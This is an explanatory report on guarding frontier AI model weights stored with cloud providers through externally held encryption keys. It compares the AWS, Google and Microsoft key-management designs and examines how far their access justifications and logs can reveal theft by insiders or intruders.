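# Externally Held Encryption Keys and Access Justifications for AI Model Weights in the Cloud

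## Encrypted model weights on rented machines

An externally held encryption key is one that a company keeps outside the cloud where its data is stored. The cloud provider stores the encrypted files, but its systems cannot decrypt them without sending a request to a key service run by the company or by a third party on its behalf. The company can refuse requests and keep its own log of requests and responses. Google sells this arrangement as Cloud External Key Manager, with a feature called Key Access Justifications that attaches a coded reason to each request. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a counterpart called External Key Store.

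These general-purpose designs bear on a problem that is acute for developers of frontier AI models (the most capable models of their time), because their most valuable files sit on machines that belong to other companies. A developer that holds its own key controls that key and may have a good record of each use. It is easy to mistake this for a record of who has seen the weights, but even a complete log of key uses does not necessarily show that.

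### What there is to steal

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. To produce them, a developer pays for data, chips and research. In a study of how to protect weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. Those prices are old, but the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it is the reason to steal weights. A thief who has them needs only some computing power and the model's architecture to run the model, and may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

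A stolen copy of the weights runs without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and nobody can take it back. By 2024 RAND knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day had leaked irreversibly. Because the original stays in place, the owner learns of the theft only if access records show it or the copy turns up elsewhere.

RAND sorted the possible thieves into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined a security level for each. OC1 covers amateurs and untargeted attacks. OC2 covers professional hackers who make a moderate effort or attack whatever target is open. OC3 covers criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees. OC4 covers the standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, of which the top states can carry out more than a hundred a year. OC5 covers the few operations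 that the most capable states prioritize. In 2024 RAND thought that no developer could yet reach the security level for OC5.

A cloud host is hard to place on this scale. RAND counted cloud providers' data centres as a protection at the lowest of its security levels. It also listed suppliers among the routes to the weights, covering both the services and equipment that an organisation uses and the vendors with access to its information. Both judgements seem right. A large provider probably guards its buildings better than a young AI company would, but an engineer inside that provider, or a spy with the engineer's credentials, starts with access that an outside attacker would have to gain.

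### Whose machines they are

The two best-known independent developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, both depend heavily on rented capacity. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it was using over one million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and serve its Claude models, under an expanded agreement for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. It called AWS its primary training and cloud provider. Anthropic also trains and runs Claude on Google's TPUs and Nvidia's processors, and expects several gigawatts of new TPU capacity to start arriving in 2027 (Anthropic, 2026).

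Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, found Microsoft named as a third main cloud supplier in the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, along with deals for up to $120.5 billion of capacity from SpaceX through 2029. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once Anthropic's suppliers, competitors, investors and customers. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned that they may "gain insight" into its business and its computing needs. This warning concerns commercial intelligence, a lesser worry than stolen weights, but the same suppliers also house the weights. Anthropic has started leasing data centres more directly, under a plan it calls Anthropic Direct, but its partners will still manage the buildings.

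OpenAI's arrangements are at least as spread out. OpenAI (2025) announced a $38 billion agreement for AWS clusters that can handle work ranging from answering ChatGPT users to training its next models. Three months later, OpenAI (2026) expanded that agreement by $100 billion over eight years and committed to about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity. Oracle owns the chips that OpenAI uses at a site under construction in New Mexico, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reported that the infrastructure company TensorWave would also supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of capacity over six years.

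Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) published in April, Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner and also keeps a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property "for models and products" through 2032. OpenAI did not say whether the licence includes copies of the weights. If it does, withholding a key from Microsoft would make little sense, and the question would be what Microsoft does with files that it may lawfully open. Neither developer mentioned in these announcements who holds its encryption keys.

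### One file, two keys

The safest place for an encryption key is a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without exposing them. But passing terabytes of model weights through an HSM each time a server starts is impractical. The usual solution is envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts the weights and a second key, kept in the HSM, encrypts the first key.

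Take a weight file *W* of two terabytes, which is what a trillion parameters fill at two bytes each. The developer's software generates a random data key *d*, only 32 bytes long, and encrypts the file with it. It then has *d* itself encrypted under a wrapping key *k*, which stays in the HSM. In the notation that AWS uses, with shorter names, there are two operations:

*C* = Encrypt(*d*, *W*)

*e* = Encrypt(*k*, *d*)

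The software stores *C* and *e* together and erases the plain copy of *d*. Anyone who steals the disk gets an unreadable file and an unreadable key. The developer could encrypt *k* under another key, but as AWS points out, the chain must end with a key in plain form. That top key should be kept in hardware.

A key management service (KMS) sits between the file and the HSM. This cloud service holds wrapping keys, or forwards requests to use them, and checks permissions. When a server needs the model, the following steps happen in order:

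1. The server, or the provider's storage service on its behalf, fetches *C* and *e*.
2. It sends *e* to the KMS and names the wrapping key that should open it.
3. The KMS checks that the caller has permission and passes *e* to the HSM.
4. The HSM decrypts *e* with *k*, and the KMS sends the plain data key *d* back to the caller.
5. The caller decrypts *C* with *d*, and the weights go into the server's memory.

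The wrapping key has not moved, and the KMS has handled 32 bytes out of two terabytes. The KMS has no part in what the server does afterwards, so its log is the same no matter how much of the file the server reads, how many times, or where the contents go next.

Step 5 also changes the weights from data at rest, which is encrypted in storage, to data in use, which a machine has decrypted into memory. Encryption at rest protects well against stolen disks, stray backups and storage folders left open to the internet. However, a server that answers users' questions keeps the weights in use for as long as it runs, which may be weeks. Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications* says that the justifications govern only the change from rest to use, although Google applies other protections to data in use.

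### Who can use the wrapping key without asking

Cloud companies offer several ways to manage *k*. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Choosing the Right Key Responsibility Model* (2026), a guide from an industry body, acknowledges that the common abbreviations for them have no agreed meaning. A more reliable way to tell them apart is by who can use the wrapping key without asking anyone else.

| Arrangement | Where the wrapping key sits | Who can use it without asking | Who logs its use in the cloud |
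|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-managed key | Provider's KMS | Provider | Provider |
| Customer-managed key | Provider's KMS, under rules the customer sets | Provider | Provider |
| Imported key ("bring your own key") | Provider's KMS, with a copy at the customer's | Provider; the customer too, with its own copy | Provider |
| Externally held key ("hold your own key") | Customer's external key manager | Customer | Customer and provider, separately |

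With a provider-managed key, the customer switches encryption on and does little else. The provider generates, stores, uses and periodically replaces the key.

With a customer-managed key, the customer decides which of its staff and programs may use the key, and when to replace or delete it. It can let an application use a key that the application's own programmers cannot alter. If the customer suspects a break-in, it can have the key revoked quickly, but the Cloud Security Alliance describes this as a power to "instruct" the provider to revoke it. The customer relies on the provider's software to enforce its rules.

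A customer that imports a key generates *k* on its own equipment, so it knows how the key was made and has a spare if the provider loses it. It then gives the provider a working copy. The Cloud Security Alliance says that, for both imported and customer-managed keys, the provider can decrypt the data as long as the key works inside the provider's KMS.

Providers have a partial reply to this. Wrapping keys in AWS KMS never leave AWS's HSMs, so a dishonest engineer cannot take one. This protection is valuable, and it may well be enough against most of the attackers in RAND's first three classes. But a thief does not need to possess *k*. The thief only needs the HSM to decrypt *e* once, and an HSM will do that for anyone who can send it a command that looks properly authorised.

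Only the externally held key changes the result of the test. The customer's external key manager holds *k*, so the provider can no longer decrypt without asking. Its KMS has to send *e* out of the cloud and wait for a reply. The Cloud Security Alliance says this arrangement gives "high assurance" that the provider cannot decrypt certain data. That is fair for an archived model that no server ever loads, but too generous for a model in daily service, because every load leaves the plain data key on a machine in the provider's building.

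Some arrangements are hybrids. AWS, for example, also accepts wrapping keys from CloudHSM, a cluster of HSMs that the customer controls and AWS houses. The same test applies here. If the provider's KMS can send *e* to the device and get *d* back without going through a system of the customer's, the arrangement is no better for watching the provider than keeping the key in the KMS.

### Whose log it is

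Every big provider keeps an audit log of key use, such as AWS CloudTrail or Google's Cloud Audit Logs. These logs are good enough for most of what a developer wants to know. For example, a developer can use them to check which employee's account loaded a model on a given night. The provider has no reason to lie about this and has a commercial interest in recording it accurately.

The KMS log cannot settle whether the weights were taken if the developer suspects the provider, or an intruder who has got deep enough into the provider's systems to control the KMS. As long as the wrapping key is inside that KMS, the provider both carries out the decryption and writes the log entry for it. Someone who controlled both could use the key without recording it, or record the use under the name of one of the developer's own servers. The developer should therefore expect to see a clean log whether or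 not anyone had taken the weights.

The suspicion is reasonable even if the provider has no intention of robbing its customers. RAND included both Google and Microsoft in its list of organisations that had suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. A theft could also be hidden among legitimate activity. Google Cloud explains that automated systems account for most key use, in the course of serving the customer's own requests, but that its employees may also need to start operations that use a customer's keys to make backups, resolve a support request, repair corrupted storage, or investigate fraud or abuse. A decryption that the customer did not ask for is therefore not proof of wrongdoing, and an intruder who can pass for a support engineer can explain it as support work.

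Published advice on securing weights does not yet address this point. In 2024 RAND recommended that developers, from its second security level upwards, keep all their keys in a key management system and log every sensitive interaction with the weights. At the fourth level, where the attackers are intelligence agencies, it added confidential computing, a hardware technique for shielding data in use, and hardware protection for the monitoring logs, which implies that a capable thief will attack the logs too. RAND's current guidance for deployed models, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, has six controls for weights. They include encryption at rest and in transit (while the file crosses a network), hardware-based encryption for stored weights, access according to a person's role, and storage on secure servers instead of local devices. These controls are sound, but none deals with who should hold the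 wrapping key or who should write the log of its use. A developer could follow all six with a key managed entirely by its cloud provider.

If the wrapping key is kept outside the provider's cloud, the provider or an intruder in its systems must send a request to a machine the developer controls each time it needs a data key unwrapped. The developer can record these requests in a log the provider cannot edit, although the provider can still write anything in its own log. Once a data key is in a running server's memory, it can be used again without a new request, so the developer's log will not show that use.

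## How a decryption request reaches a key held outside the cloud

Cloud companies use "external" loosely. In this report, an externally held key is a wrapping key that the provider's KMS can use only by sending a request to a key manager outside the provider's control, which can refuse the request.

Microsoft's *External Key Management* instead defines the approach by location. Organizations generate, store and manage their keys outside cloud infrastructure and use them to protect data inside it. A key's location is easier to check than who can use it, but it matters less, because a key kept on the developer's premises gives no protection if the provider can use it at will.

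After the key manager unwraps the data key, both the AWS and Google designs return it to the provider, although the definition does not require this. Most of these products' limits follow from the provider receiving the unwrapped key.

### AWS External Key Store

AWS launched External Key Store in November 2022. According to AWS's *External key stores*, AWS KMS sends every request to an external key store proxy, a program that the customer supplies and runs, and never contacts the customer's key manager directly. Key managers from different vendors accept different commands, so the proxy translates AWS's requests into commands that the customer's key manager accepts. A customer can buy a proxy, write one, or start from AWS's sample.

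To set this up, a developer creates a 256-bit wrapping key *k* in its own key manager, then creates an entry in AWS KMS that points to *k* by an identifier. AWS's *External Key Store Proxy API Specification* (2024) calls this entry a "shell" key because creating it produces no key material in the customer's system. The entry also comes with a second key, *a*, which AWS generates and uses only inside its HSMs.

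Suppose the developer now stores its two-terabyte weight file *W* in Amazon S3, AWS's main storage service:

1. S3 requests a new data key from AWS KMS.
2. AWS KMS generates the data key *d* and encrypts it with *a*. Call the result *x*.
3. AWS KMS signs a request containing *x* and the identifier of *k*, and sends it to the proxy.
4. The proxy checks the signature, applies any rules the developer has set about who may use the key, and passes *x* to the key manager.
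5. The key manager encrypts *x* with *k* and returns the result, *e*, through the proxy.
6. AWS KMS gives S3 both *d* and *e*.
7. S3 encrypts *W* with *d* to make the stored file *C*, erases *d*, and keeps *e* beside *C*.

The stored data key therefore has two layers of encryption, with the customer's on the outside:

*e* = Encrypt(*k*, Encrypt(*a*, *d*))

AWS calls this double encryption. When a server needs the model, the layers come off in the opposite order:

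1. The server requests the file, and S3 sends *e* to AWS KMS.
2. AWS KMS checks that the caller has permission and sends *e* to the proxy with the identifier of *k*.
3. The proxy makes its own checks, and the key manager removes the outer layer. It returns *x*, which is still encrypted with *a*.
4. AWS KMS removes the inner layer and now has *d*.
5. AWS KMS gives *d* to S3, which decrypts *C* and sends the weights to the server.

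If the proxy refuses or does not reply, AWS KMS still has only *e*, and the file stays encrypted. AWS described the proxy at launch as "effectively a kill switch" for the customer, but services that already have a data key in memory can keep using it for a time.

The requests reach the proxy either over the internet or through a private connection to a virtual private cloud (VPC), a network that the customer controls inside AWS. AWS expects customers to use the internet for trials and the private connection for production. Both routes carry little traffic because the weights never pass through the proxy. A proxy has to accept inputs of up to 4,300 bytes, which is ample for a data key.

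### The four operations

The proxy has to support only four operations. Encrypt adds the customer's layer to a data key, and Decrypt removes it. GetKeyMetadata returns a key's type, its permitted uses and whether it is enabled. AWS KMS calls it when the developer creates the shell key, and the creation fails unless *k* is an enabled 256-bit key that can both encrypt and decrypt. AWS KMS calls GetHealthStatus every few minutes to check whether the key manager is working, and gets back details including the vendor, model and condition of each key manager behind the proxy.

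The interface has no operation that creates, deletes, exports or alters a key in the customer's system, so an intruder with complete control of AWS KMS could not use it to steal or destroy *k*. The intruder could still request decryptions, which would be enough to obtain the weights if the proxy allowed them.

A Decrypt request is riskier when it comes from ReEncrypt, an AWS KMS command that takes a data key wrapped under one KMS key and wraps it under another without showing the plain data key to the caller. If the old key is external, AWS specifies that its KMS sends the proxy a Decrypt request to remove the customer's layer of encryption. The new key could be a standard one inside AWS KMS, in which case the caller would have a wrapped copy of *d* that AWS could open without contacting the developer again. Each request includes the name of the KMS command that triggered it, so a developer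 can set its proxy to refuse requests triggered by ReEncrypt.

For the customer's layer, AWS requires AES-256 in Galois/Counter Mode, or AES-256-GCM. The key manager uses *k* and an initialization vector *v*, a value of 12 or 16 bytes that should be new each time, to generate a stream of random-looking bits, *S*(*k*, *v*). It combines this stream with the input *x*, bit by bit, using the exclusive-or operation:

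*c* = *x* ⊕ *S*(*k*, *v*)

Applying the same stream again turns *c* back into *x*. This keeps *x* secret but doesn't protect it against tampering, since flipping a bit of *c* flips the same bit of *x*. So the key manager also computes a 16-byte authentication tag from *k*, *v*, *c* and any extra data in the request. When it decrypts, it recomputes the tag and rejects the input if the two tags differ. The *e* that S3 stores contains *c*, *v*, the tag and up to 20 further bytes, in which the key manager can record details such as the version of *k* it used.

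A tag can detect damage but cannot repair it, and a damaged *e* would make all two terabytes of *C* unreadable. To guard against this, AWS KMS can request a hash, a short fingerprint of the package, along with the wrapped key. It then computes its own hash of the package it received. If the two hashes differ, it reports an error before S3 saves *e* or erases the plain copy of *d*.

### What double encryption protects, and from whom

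AWS gives two reasons for adding its own layer: the data key is always at least as well protected as it would be under a standard KMS key, and nobody can read it on its way to the proxy. The first reason matters because AWS doesn't control the quality of its customers' equipment. If a faulty key manager uses the same initialization vector twice with GCM, for instance, anyone who sees both ciphertexts can work out how the two inputs differ. With AWS's layer underneath, the inputs are already encrypted, so the difference reveals nothing useful.

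The developer's key manager never sees *d*. This is easy to miss because the specification names the field that carries *x* "plaintext". An employee of the developer who copied *k* and every *e* would still need AWS KMS to remove the inner layer of encryption. RAND counted disgruntled employees among the likely thieves of weights, so this is a benefit, though few developers would choose an external key to guard against their own key team.

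The disadvantage is that the developer cannot recover the weights without AWS, even if it has *k*, *e* and *C*. The developer also cannot recreate a KMS key it has deleted, because AWS includes metadata unique to that key in everything the key encrypts. A developer that wants to be able to leave AWS, or to recover from a mistake such as deleting the key, needs another copy of the weights that does not depend on the KMS key.

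AWS concludes that neither it nor the holder of the external key can decrypt alone. This is accurate for a file in storage. Once a model has started loading, the two sides are no longer in equal positions:

| During a load | S3 | AWS KMS | Customer's proxy and key manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's wrapping key *k* | No | No | Yes, in the key manager |
| AWS's key *a* | No | Yes | No |
| Data key with AWS's layer only, *x* | No | Yes | Yes |
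| Plain data key *d* | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plain weights *W* | Yes | No | No |

AWS KMS creates *d* and recovers it at each load that needs a decryption request. If any of AWS's systems kept *d* after a single approved request, they could decrypt the file any number of times. The storage service is usually designed to erase *d*, though some services keep it for a while to avoid repeated requests. The developer has to trust AWS about this because the developer's key manager has no access to *d*.

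The August 2026 version of AWS's *External key stores* lists the product as available in every region that has AWS KMS except Beijing and Ningxia. The product works with any AWS service that accepts customer-managed symmetric keys.

### Google Cloud External Key Manager

Google Cloud's *Cloud KMS release notes* date the beta version of Cloud External Key Manager (Cloud EKM) to December 2019, almost three years before AWS's launch. At first it covered only the BigQuery database, virtual machine disks and direct calls to Google's KMS. Google Cloud now lists dozens of supported services, including Cloud Storage, the Managed Lustre file system and Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running models. A developer could therefore use external keys in most places it would store weights at Google. The release notes record no change to Cloud EKM itself between January and early August 2026.

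Google's Cloud EKM communicates directly with a key manager from a supported vendor and does not require a separate proxy. The vendor is responsible for making its product handle Google's requests. The entry in Google's KMS contains a web address or path that refers to the customer's key, along with a key of Google's own, which Google calls internal key material. The customer's *k* is the external key material, and it never leaves the key manager.

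Call Google's internal key *g*. When a developer stores a weight file, Google's storage service sends the data key *d* to Cloud KMS, which encrypts it with *g* and forwards the result to the customer's key manager. The key manager adds the outer layer:

*e* = Encrypt(*k*, Encrypt(*g*, *d*))

To load the model, the storage service sends *e* to Cloud KMS, which forwards it to the external key manager. The key manager checks that the customer has given this Google Cloud project permission to use *k*. If Key Access Justifications is switched on, the key manager also compares the reason code in the request with the customer's policy. If it approves the request, it removes the outer layer of encryption and returns Encrypt(*g*, *d*). Cloud KMS removes the remaining layer and gives *d* to the storage service.

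The layers are in the same order as at AWS, and the outcome is the same. Google says that it never stores or caches the customer's wrapping key, *k*, and nothing in the design gives reason to doubt it. *Hold your own key with Google Cloud External Key Manager* (Chuvakin and Lee, 2021) quotes a broader marketing claim from a Google white paper, that a rogue employee "can never access encryption keys because the provider does not have the keys". This is true of *k*, but Google's systems hold *d*, the key that decrypts the weights, in plain form when they decrypt a file.

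Google can reach the key manager over the internet or over a private network, an option that has been generally available since March 2022. If Google uses the internet, the keys must be manually managed. The customer creates *k* in its key manager, gives the Google Cloud project permission to use it, and enters the key's reference in Cloud KMS. If the customer later replaces or destroys a version of the key, it must make the change in both the key manager and Cloud KMS.

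A customer that connects to its key manager over a private network can instead choose coordinated keys, which Google introduced in March 2023. The customer then does its routine key management in Cloud KMS, and Google's systems send matching requests to the key manager to create a key, replace a key with a new version, or destroy a version. Google's systems cannot change the permissions in the customer's system or its policy on reason codes. The customer must first allow these requests and can withdraw that permission later.

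These commands, which AWS's interface lacks, barely affect the secrecy of the weights, because a new key does not open old files and Google still cannot relax the rules on an existing key. The power to destroy keys is more worrying, but double encryption already lets either side make the customer's files unreadable. Google could do so by destroying *g*, just as AWS could by destroying *a*.

Coordination makes sabotage easier, because an intruder with administrator rights over the developer's keys in Cloud KMS could order the destruction of both keys from one place. Google delays the destruction, by default for 30 days on new keys, and the developer can restore the key version during that time. A developer that uses coordinated keys should therefore set an alert for destruction orders or deny its key manager permission to carry them out.

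### Microsoft's preview for Azure

Microsoft, OpenAI's primary cloud partner, announced its counterpart only in July 2026. Its *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview* describes a path much like the one at AWS. An Azure service sends a wrapped data key to Managed HSM, a Microsoft key service that gives each customer a dedicated set of HSM partitions. Managed HSM forwards the key to a proxy run by the customer or a partner, and the customer's own HSM unwraps it. The interface is an open specification, and Eviden's *EKM (External Key Management)* reports implementing preview version 0.1. Customers have to request access through their Microsoft account team, so this is not yet a finished product that developers can plan around.

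Microsoft does not mention adding its own layer of encryption. If it adds none, the customer's HSM would handle data keys in plaintext, and a developer with a copy of *C* and *e* could decrypt its files without Microsoft's help. Azure would receive *d* with or without the extra layer.

Microsoft recommends the feature only to customers whose regulations or contracts demand it, and says it is about "meeting specific regulatory constraints, not increasing baseline security". AWS likewise thinks that for most customers the added risks will exceed the "perceived security benefits". Both are probably right about most customers. But they are comparing external keys with well-run HSMs of their own. That comparison assumes the provider is trustworthy, so it is of little use to a customer who wants to limit how much they have to trust the provider. A developer of frontier models may be one of the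 few customers with that concern and the money to act on it.

### Who runs the key manager, and where

In some arrangements, it is not obvious that the key is external. For example, Google offers a partner-managed version of Cloud EKM, in which another company creates and manages the keys for the customer. Google aims this at customers with sovereignty requirements, which are rules that keep data and keys under the control of a particular country or region. The key is external to Google, which has to send each wrapped data key to a system it does not run, but the developer does not hold the key either. The partner approves the requests and writes the log, so the developer would need a live copy of that log and a contractual right to have requests refused.

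The same applies when a developer rents its key manager as an online service. Thales' *AWS Custom Key Store APIs*, for example, describes how the vendor's CipherTrust Data Security Platform Service carries out the encryptions and decryptions that AWS KMS requests. A developer should find out whose machines such a service runs on. If they belonged to AWS, AWS could still access the key unless special hardware prevented it.

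AWS requires the key manager to be outside AWS but allows it to be anywhere else, including in another company's cloud. Anthropic rents from both AWS and Google, so in principle it could protect its files at AWS with a key that it keeps at Google, which would satisfy the definition. Google would control the machine running the key manager, but because of double encryption, that machine would handle only data keys that AWS had already encrypted. A thief would therefore need access inside both companies to open the files. This benefit mostly disappears if the same weights are also in use at Google, because the thief could target that copy instead.

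A key manager in the provider's own building is harder to judge, and the three examples below come out differently.

Google has sold Bare Metal Rack HSM since April 2024. Customers place their own HSMs in facilities next to Google Cloud, and Google Cloud says that Cloud EKM can work with them. A key in one of these HSMs counts as externally held if only the customer can operate the HSM. An HSM resists tampering, so someone with access to the building would have trouble extracting *k*. An ordinary server in the same rack lacks this protection, so the developer should send its key-release record somewhere else.

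Google's Single-tenant Cloud HSM, which became generally available in December 2025, is not an external key system, because Google manages the HSMs and a model can load without any wrapped data key leaving Google's cloud. Customers do have strong control over how the cluster is run, since they must approve administrative changes with keys they keep outside Google Cloud, but they don't approve each decryption.

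AWS's published sample proxy includes a settings file for AWS's own CloudHSM clusters. With those settings, requests would leave AWS KMS, pass through the developer's proxy and return to an AWS building. This arrangement contradicts AWS's definition of an external key manager, and the file is presumably there for testing. The developer would get a log from its proxy, but would again rely on AWS's hardware to keep AWS away from the key.

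AWS also supports running the proxy inside AWS, on a virtual machine in the customer's VPC, while the key manager stays outside. This arrangement does not expose any data keys, because the proxy handles only *x* and *e*. However, the rules about who may use the key, and perhaps the log, are then on a machine that AWS hosts. An intruder who took over that machine could use the proxy's access to the key manager and bypass both the rules and the log, so the key manager needs to keep its own log.

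### When the provider never receives the data key

Microsoft has an older product, Double Key Encryption, that puts the two layers in the opposite order. It protects Office documents and emails. Wirth and Wigand, in *Double Key Encryption*, a planning guide published by Microsoft, explain the steps. When a user saves a sensitive document, the Office program on the user's own computer generates a data key *d* and encrypts the document with it. The program wraps *d* with a key from a service that the customer runs, and then wraps the result with a key from Microsoft. If *m* is Microsoft's key,

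*e* = Encrypt(*m*, Encrypt(*k*, *d*))

Here *k* and *m* are key pairs. Anyone can wrap with the public key of a pair, but unwrapping requires the private key. To open the document, the user's computer sends *e* to Microsoft, which checks the user's rights and removes the outer layer. The computer then sends the result to the customer's service, which makes its own check, removes the inner layer and returns *d* to the computer.

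The party that removes the innermost layer of encryption gets the data key. At AWS and Google that party is the provider. With Double Key Encryption it is the customer, so Microsoft stores the document but never has the data key. This is stricter than an externally held key, which the provider can use with permission. But Microsoft's online services cannot index or search these documents or display them in a browser, and its Copilot assistant cannot read them, according to Microsoft's *What is Double Key Encryption (DKE)?* Microsoft expects customers to reserve Double Key Encryption for about 5 percent of their data.

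Even this design can fail if the customer runs its half carelessly. Microsoft's sample version of the customer's service keeps *k* in a file, and its instructions propose running the service on Azure, which would leave both keys with Microsoft. The sample also uses Microsoft's login system to decide who may use *k*, so a thief with a stolen or forged login could get through both layers. Wirth and Wigand treat the sample as a way to learn the system, and suggest an HSM or a virtual machine with encrypted memory for customers who do not trust their host.

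They also call it a "common misconception" that moving the key manager into the customer's own building keeps the provider out. If a cloud service does the decrypting, the customer has to let that service's account use the key, and the service has to store the account's credentials in the cloud. The AWS and Google designs both work this way. Double Key Encryption avoids the problem because a person's laptop does the decrypting. A frontier model cannot work that way because only the machines its developer rents can run it for millions of users.

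Client-side encryption comes closer to something a developer could use. The developer's own software encrypts the weights before uploading them, so the provider's storage service never handles the unencrypted file. AWS supports this for keys in an external key store through a programming toolkit, the AWS Encryption SDK. But with such a key, the toolkit still obtains the data key *d* from AWS KMS, so AWS KMS still has access to *d* even though S3 no longer does.

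A developer can also bypass the provider's KMS. Its software generates *d*, sends it directly to the developer's key manager for wrapping, and uploads only *C* and *e*. This does not meet the definition of an externally held key, because the provider's KMS never sends a request. It is the better choice for an archived model, because the provider never receives *d* through an approved request and the developer can decrypt the files in any cloud or outside the cloud. The provider's own services cannot load these files, so the arrangement suits a developer that runs its own software on rented machines better than one that relies on a managed platform like Vertex AI.

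The advantage shrinks when the model is deployed. The developer's loading software runs on a rented server, which has to fetch the data key *d* from the key manager and hold both *d* and the weights in memory. The provider's KMS and storage service take no part in decryption, but the provider still controls the underlying machine. Someone with that control could read *d* from memory, unless the hardware encrypts the memory, and could also copy the credentials that the server uses to request keys.

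## Access justifications and who writes them

A wrapped data key looks the same whether a server needs it to answer users' questions or a thief wants it to copy the model. The external key manager therefore has to approve or refuse each request based on the information the provider sends with it. Google can send a coded reason, which it calls a justification. AWS sends no reason but identifies the caller, the command and sometimes the network the request came from.

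### How a reason reaches the key manager

In *Key Access Justifications*, Valente (2019) announced Google's justification codes for the BigQuery database and for virtual machines and their disks. Google Cloud's *Key Access Justifications release notes* date the general release to February 2021. Once a developer has enrolled a key, Google's systems generate a code for each cryptographic operation that uses it, including direct calls to Cloud KMS. For keys that existed before enrolment, the codes can take up to 24 hours to start.

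When a server uses one of the developer's own accounts to load the weight file from Cloud Storage, Google's systems classify the request as CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS and send that code to the external key manager along with the wrapped data key. The key manager refuses the request unless the developer's policy accepts both the code and the Google account making the request.

The developer writes the policy in the key manager's own software. Google Cloud's *View and act on justifications* lists two vendors that support this, Fortanix and Thales. According to Thales' *Managing Google EKM Endpoint Policies*, an administrator of the Thales product can use a form to list the justification codes to accept and the Google accounts that may use the key. The administrator can also edit the policy as text for Open Policy Agent, an open-source program that evaluates such rules. A sound policy refuses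 every request by default and allows only those with both a listed account and a listed code.

Developers should not rely on the vendor's examples. Thales's sample policy accepts nine of Google's twelve codes, including those for legal requests and for requests with no stated reason, and the line that would restrict accounts is disabled. Thales said in an older version of its guide that a new connection accepted every account and every reason by default, so a developer who kept those defaults would collect reasons but never refuse one.

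Google also writes the justification code into its Cloud KMS audit log, but only after the operation has finished, so nobody can use that entry to stop a decryption. A developer can still compare the entry with its own key-release record, which logs requests and answers.

If the wrapping key is inside Google's KMS, the developer can set a similar policy there, but Google then both writes the reason and decides whether it satisfies the policy. This protects reasonably well against careless staff but poorly against an intruder who controls the KMS.

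### The twelve codes

The definitions in this table come from Google Cloud's *Justification reason codes*. For some codes, Google also describes the effect of refusing them. Effects marked "probably" are inferences from the definitions.

| Code | When Google uses it | If the customer refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS | A customer's account uses data that it has permission to use, directly or through activity such as logging | The customer's service stops |
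| GOOGLE_INITIATED_SYSTEM_OPERATION | Automated systems index, cache, split, back up or check data, or test the key | The customer's service stops |
| MODIFIED_CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS | Customer access, within seven days of a root-account reset or emergency access by Google | The service probably stops until the seven days are over |
| MODIFIED_GOOGLE_INITIATED_SYSTEM_OPERATION | A system operation, within the same seven days | The service probably stops until the seven days are over |
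| CUSTOMER_INITIATED_SUPPORT | Staff work on the customer's support request | Google cannot resolve the few requests that need sensitive data |
| GOOGLE_INITIATED_SERVICE | Staff debug a complex problem, repair storage or give proactive support | The service is less reliable and recovers less well from outages |
| GOOGLE_RESPONSE_TO_PRODUCTION_ALERT | Staff check whether a suspected outage affects the customer, or ensure backup and recovery | Recovery from outages is probably slower |
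| GOOGLE_INITIATED_REVIEW | Google investigates security, fraud, abuse or compliance | Probably little effect on the service |
| THIRD_PARTY_DATA_REQUEST | Google responds to a legal request | Probably little effect on the service |
| CUSTOMER_AUTHORIZED_WORKFLOW_SERVICING | A fault prevents a more precise code, or a service does not support the codes | The customer risks an outage |
| REASON_UNSPECIFIED | No code is available because of a temporary error, a bug or something else | The customer risks an outage if it uses services that do not fully support the codes |
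| REASON_NOT_EXPECTED | A service involved in the request does not fully support the codes | The customer risks an outage if it uses such services |

A developer has to accept the justification code CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS to serve a model. The code covers any use that the developer's own permission rules allow, including use by a thief who has stolen a loading server's credentials. The developer can therefore use it to distinguish its own accounts from Google's staff, but not to tell a legitimate load from a theft.

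GOOGLE_INITIATED_SYSTEM_OPERATION is just as unavoidable and covers more than its name suggests. It covers backups, which are full copies of the data, health checks on the key, and services that Google manages for the customer, such as a group of virtual machines that Google creates and replaces automatically. Google says the software managing such a group can trigger a decryption but cannot see the decrypted data, and that every request with this code serves a customer workload. The developer's key manager cannot verify either claim.

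The developer has more choice over the codes for human access. It loses little by refusing support requests, because Google's frontline staff have no access to sensitive customer data anyway. GOOGLE_INITIATED_SERVICE is harder to refuse, because it includes repairs to damaged storage. A frontier developer with a second copy of its weights can probably accept slower repairs, so it could refuse this code by default and allow it for an agreed period when Google needs to fix something.

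If the developer refuses requests with the code THIRD_PARTY_DATA_REQUEST, an authority that wants the stored weights has to approach the developer for the key. Refusing does not protect weights already in a server's memory. In a paper on how it controls its own staff, Google Cloud (2020) said that only its legal team can generate a valid legal justification, and that it notifies the customer "when legally permitted". Google's definition of the code does not specify what the key manager would receive if a court had ordered Google to keep a request secret.

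The two MODIFIED codes are most useful as alarms. They are triggered when a Google administrator resets the root-access account, which has the most power over an organisation's cloud, or when Google uses emergency access on anything in the same project or folder as the weights. A thief who has persuaded Google's support staff that they work for the developer could plausibly seek such a reset. But emergency work on an unrelated database could also set off the alarm. Developers should therefore keep the weights in a separate folder, and decide in advance who may stop a model for up to a week in response to one of these codes.

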